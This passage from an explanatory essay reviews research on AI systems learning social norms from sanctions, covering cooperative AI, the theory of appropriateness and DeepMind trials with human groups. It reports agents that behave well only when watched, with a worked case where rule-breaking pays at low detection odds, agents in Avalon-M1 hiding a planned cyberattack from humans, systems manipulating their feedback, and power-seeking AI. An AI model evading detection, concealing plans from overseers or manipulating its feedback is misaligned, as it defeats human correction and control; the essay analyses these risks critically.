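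Adding a penalty for broken vases would not fix the problem, because how much a vase matters depends on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients also believe it is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want the system to predict how the community would judge an action and to count predicted condemnation as a loss, rather than have designers write the community's values into the system.

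Suppose pushing past the vase saves the robot time worth 1, and condemnation counts as a loss of 10. If the robot thinks people are 80 percent likely to condemn it, the expected loss is 8, so it goes around. In the medical emergency, the chance might be 5 percent and the expected loss 0.5, so by the same calculation it pushes on, without needing a rule about vases.

This skill is needed even when laws are written down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in their work on silly rules that even deciding whether a car has broken a numerical speed limit can depend on visibility and whether children are nearby.

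*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) starts from the claim that AI systems will have to get along with others. It proposes a field of research that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The field would study how agents understand one another, communicate, make commitments and build institutions, including informal norms. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver may make room only if the car can commit to moving on and not staying in that driver's lane.

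Dafoe and colleagues want to keep this field distinct from alignment. The distinction is useful because two self-driving cars, each perfectly aligned with its owner, could still block each other at a junction.

*A theory of appropriateness* goes further and treats alignment as the wrong goal. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They reject the assumption that people with enough time and information would agree on one set of values, and ask instead how people who will go on disagreeing can live together. They make four recommendations. AI systems should have far more information about their situation. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use. Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval, which the paper calls a "universal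 interface". Authority over AI should be spread across users, developers, platforms and regulators.

### Language models already know many of the rules

The argument looked stronger before language models. In 2016, safety researchers gave the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and such distinctions seemed hard to specify in a reward function. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* itself observes that language models have already learned that a phone is more likely to belong to someone. They have presumably learned the same about vases.

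Learning from sanctions is therefore most useful for rules that the training text doesn't cover because they are local, new or arbitrary. *NormGym* tested this case, and GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when the researchers told it the norm. If someone can state a rule, telling the model is easier than having it learn from sanctions. The remaining use for sanctions is to teach what the theory of appropriateness calls implicit norms, which people enforce but can't put into precise words, such as how close to stand to another person.

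### Groups can punish the wrong things

Sanctions show which behaviour a group enforces, and that behaviour may not be good. In *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, Coggins and Steinert (2023) criticise roboticists for assuming that norms represent good behaviour. People often follow a norm only because others expect them to. One of the seven troubles is "pluralistic ignorance", in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but uphold it because each thinks the others support it. A system that learned from their sanctions would learn the norm but not that most members privately reject it.

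Some of their other examples are really about rules that designers choose in advance. A company in western Europe might ask a panel of local people how a robot receptionist should behave, and the robot might then ask visitors to remove face coverings, which could offend some Muslim women. A robot that ignored commands containing swear words would impose its designers' manners on adults who are free to swear. Learning from the people who use the building might avoid both mistakes, though visitors from a minority group would still give only a minority of the sanctions the robot learned from.

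The theory of appropriateness accepts the main objection, acknowledging that appropriate behaviour and morally good behaviour do not always coincide. It cites slavery, which people once considered appropriate, and evidence that women are asked to do thankless tasks at work more often than men and agree more often. The simulations also support this, since some groups in Allelopathic Harvest enforced a norm that none of their members preferred.

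One reply is that predicting sanctions is different from obeying them. Someone who hides refugees from a brutal government has to know exactly what that government punishes. This is a good reason to want AI systems to be able to predict sanctions, but it doesn't justify the proposal to count every predicted condemnation as a loss. The system would also need a standard for deciding when the loss is worth accepting, and sanctions alone can't provide one.

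Leibo and colleagues look for that standard in institutions. They say a pluralistic society can defend some limits, such as the condemnation of war crimes, without claiming that these are timeless truths. If authorities overlap, a regulator could overrule a community that taught its chatbot to be cruel. This helps when the authorities disagree, but it would not have helped with slavery in places where law and custom both supported it.

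### Behaving well only when someone is watching

An agent that learns to avoid punishment may learn to avoid detection. Axelrod's players defected when they were unlikely to be seen, and agents in Allelopathic Harvest recoloured berries just to avoid looking idle. Suppose a forbidden act earns an agent a reward of 1 and getting caught brings a penalty of 10. If the agent is caught 5 percent of the time, the expected penalty is 0.5, so the agent does better by breaking the rule.

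Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal partly answers this. The loss in their design depends on how the community would judge the act, whether or not anyone sees it. If the system is 90 percent sure that people would condemn the act, the loss is 9 even when no one is watching. They compare this to guilt and shame, which people can feel when they only imagine being judged. Agents with the Classifier Norm Model lack this feature and obey because they are punished for disobeying.

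The harder problem is that the Classifier Norm Model treats every unpunished encounter as approval, so a harm that nobody recognised would enter its training data as acceptable behaviour. A system trained this way could predict that people would not object to something when they had only failed to notice it.

A capable system might also influence the people whose reactions it learns from. Leibo and colleagues raise this possibility and propose building decentralised feedback that becomes stronger when someone tries to manipulate it. That aim is sensible, but they don't give a mechanism for achieving it, and none of the experiments on learned sanctioning described so far tested one.

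### Outsiders and unequal power

Skill at cooperation can also harm people outside the group. Dafoe and colleagues list exclusion and coercion among the possible downsides of their research programme. Trivedi and colleagues give commitment as an example, since an agent that can credibly promise peace can usually also make credible threats. They define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, yet some of the best-scoring agents in their contest got their high scores by removing strangers.

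Training agents as a team may also make them less cooperative with the people who oversee them. For instance, the agents in *Avalon-M1* stopped telling humans about a planned cyberattack. A test that only measured cooperation within the team would not have detected this.

Sanctions also work only if the group can impose them. In Perolat and colleagues' orchard, the one agent with a time-out beam drove the other eleven off its territory, and they had no way to stop it. People might be similarly unable to stop an AI system much more capable than they are. Leibo and colleagues expect some AI systems to seek power, as some people do, and think it may be intractable to remove that motive from every system. They would rather strengthen the institutions that stop any person, company or AI system from gaining too much power.

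This division of labour is reasonable as long as no single system can overpower the institutions. If one could, its own motives would matter more than anyone's ability to sanction it. Reading norms can therefore supplement other alignment work but is a poor substitute for it.

### Learned policies tried on human groups

It is also uncertain whether findings from small grid worlds apply to large models or to people. The closest thing to a field test is three Google DeepMind projects in which researchers trained a policy on simulated players and then let it manage groups of real people playing for money. The policy acted as a central manager rather than a member of the group and did not have to learn any local norms, so the projects test only whether a way of encouraging cooperation that works in simulation also works on people.

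In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) studied a public goods game with four players and ten rounds. One player received 10 coins per round and the other three received between 2 and 10 each, depending on the version. The players' contributions were multiplied by 1.6, and a redistribution rule divided the result. They first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game, then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players. New groups of people then played under this rule and a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

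The table shows how three rival rules would divide the pot if the rich player gave 5 of their 10 coins and three poor players each gave both of theirs. The last column shows how many people voted for the learned rule over each rival across all versions of the game.

| Rival rule | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66% |
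| In proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 3.2 | 61% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins given | 2.5 | 5.0 | 55% |

The learned rule was closest to the last of these, but it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins, in effect sanctioning free-riding. When all players started with the same amount, it also overpaid contributors, which *Deep mechanism design* suggests helped them learn more quickly that giving was worthwhile. It had no reliable advantage over the closest rival when starting amounts were most unequal.

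Koster and colleagues also compared the learned rule with human referees. They trained 61 people for about an hour to divide the pot and paid them £2 for each vote they won, but 62 percent of a new group of 244 players preferred the learned rule. The researchers warn that a system trained to win votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and they say they are not proposing government by AI.

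*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) changed who interacted with whom and left the payoffs alone. Forty-eight groups of 16 people played for 15 rounds. A player who cooperated lost 0.05 for each neighbour in a network, and each neighbour gained 0.1. A planner recommended links to make or break, and the players could accept or refuse. The groups' average cooperation rate started at about 70 percent.

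| Planner | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|
| No changes to the network | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 57.0% |
| Fixed rule that groups cooperators together | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 77.7% |

Earlier methods worked by isolating defectors. The learned planner instead tended to place them in small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, and became more protective of cooperators later in the game. It raised cooperation even though defectors never earned less on average than cooperators. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which cooperation depends on punishment that outweighs the gain from defecting.

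The study closest to Harvest is *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, by Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025). Four players shared a pool of up to 200 units for 40 rounds. A manager allocated units to each player, who could keep them or return them to the pool. Returned units grew by 40 percent. The first experiment had 160 groups, 40 under each of four policies. When the manager allocated units equally, the pool usually collapsed. Allocating units in proportion to each player's last return sustained 60 percent of the pools, but never with all four players still taking part, because a player who returned nothing once received nothing from then on.

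The learned manager produced a surplus about 150 percent larger than the best simple policy's. Its Gini coefficient, where 0 is perfect equality, was a little over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 for the proportional policy. When players returned nothing, the manager typically excluded them for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple formula that imitated this behaviour. When the pool held R units, a player received

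w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (the player's share of the last round's returns), with w = (R/200)²²

At 200 units, w is 1 and everyone receives the same amount. At 190 units it is about 0.32, and at 150 it is close to zero, so allocations depend almost entirely on what players returned. A retrained version of the learned manager earned slightly more than this formula, but the formula shared the surplus more equally and players clearly preferred it. This may be partly because the researchers explained to players how the formula worked but told them only the learned manager's objective.

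These are substantial effects on real people, and they show that training in simulation can transfer. But the transfer probably worked largely because the simulated players in both studies by Koster and colleagues imitated human data. When the 2022 team instead trained a rule on virtual players that maximised their own earnings, 57 percent of people preferred the rule trained on imitators. The agents in Harvest, Cleanup and the berry experiment are much more like the earnings-maximisers, and nobody fitted them to human behaviour. The trials therefore give little reason to expect results about those agents to hold for people or language models.

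### Combining sanctions with ratings and written principles

Developers already train language models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare or score a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In Constitutional AI, developers write principles, a model judges answers against them, and those judgements guide training.

Ratings differ from the sanctions studied in this research, which come unprompted from the people a behaviour affects and can vary between communities. The theory of appropriateness compares raters to jurors, because they apply the company's instructions whether or not they agree with them. The resulting norms come mostly from the company.

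An AI system could learn from irritated replies, abandoned conversations and records of why moderators have banned people. It could also observe members of a community correcting one another, as agents with the Classifier Norm Model do. The theory doesn't support relying on a "sanction now" button, because it would lose too much detail.

A well-behaved community chatbot benefits every member, but only those who give such feedback put in the effort of correcting it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* describes this as a public goods problem, which amounts to second-order free-riding on a new task. It expresses the hope that people will correct the chatbot partly because doing so shows others that they are committed members. If only a few people give feedback, the system will learn their norms rather than the community's. A coordinated minority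 can also cause this deliberately, as users did in 2016 when they taught the chatbot Tay to produce offensive language.

Written principles and local sanctions could compensate for each other's weaknesses. Principles suit broad prohibitions, such as a ban on defamation, that should hold however many users object, while sanctions suit details that nobody could list in advance. A system might learn a new local norm from sanctions but act on it only after the norm had passed safety tests and a check against the principles. The theory includes proposals for this delay and for a layered arrangement in which the provider of the base model remains responsible for fundamental safeguards while communities adapt the rest.

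Leibo and colleagues want systems to keep learning norms throughout their use, but the experiments suggest a difficulty with this plan. Groups with the Classifier Norm Model soon lost much of what they had gained unless their classifiers stopped learning. Testing norms before they take effect might prevent this, but experiments would be needed to find out.

### Norms among AI systems

AI systems that work mainly with one another could develop norms of their own. According to the theory of appropriateness, this requires only that they copy norms imperfectly and that some norms spread more than others. They might sanction one another by restricting access to data, computing power or a network. If people could not sanction them in turn, their norms might drift away from human values. Fully separate machine societies are unlikely according to the theory, at least on Earth, because human institutions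 are so well established.

Teams of agents from different companies are a more immediate case. Stastny and colleagues have in mind systems that separate owners train, for example to negotiate contracts, and that first meet after deployment. Such systems might punish each other because they follow different standards of fairness. Flexibility helps to prevent this but also makes them easier to exploit. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off as fundamental, so a developer who tests only for successful cooperation could choose the system that is easiest to exploit.
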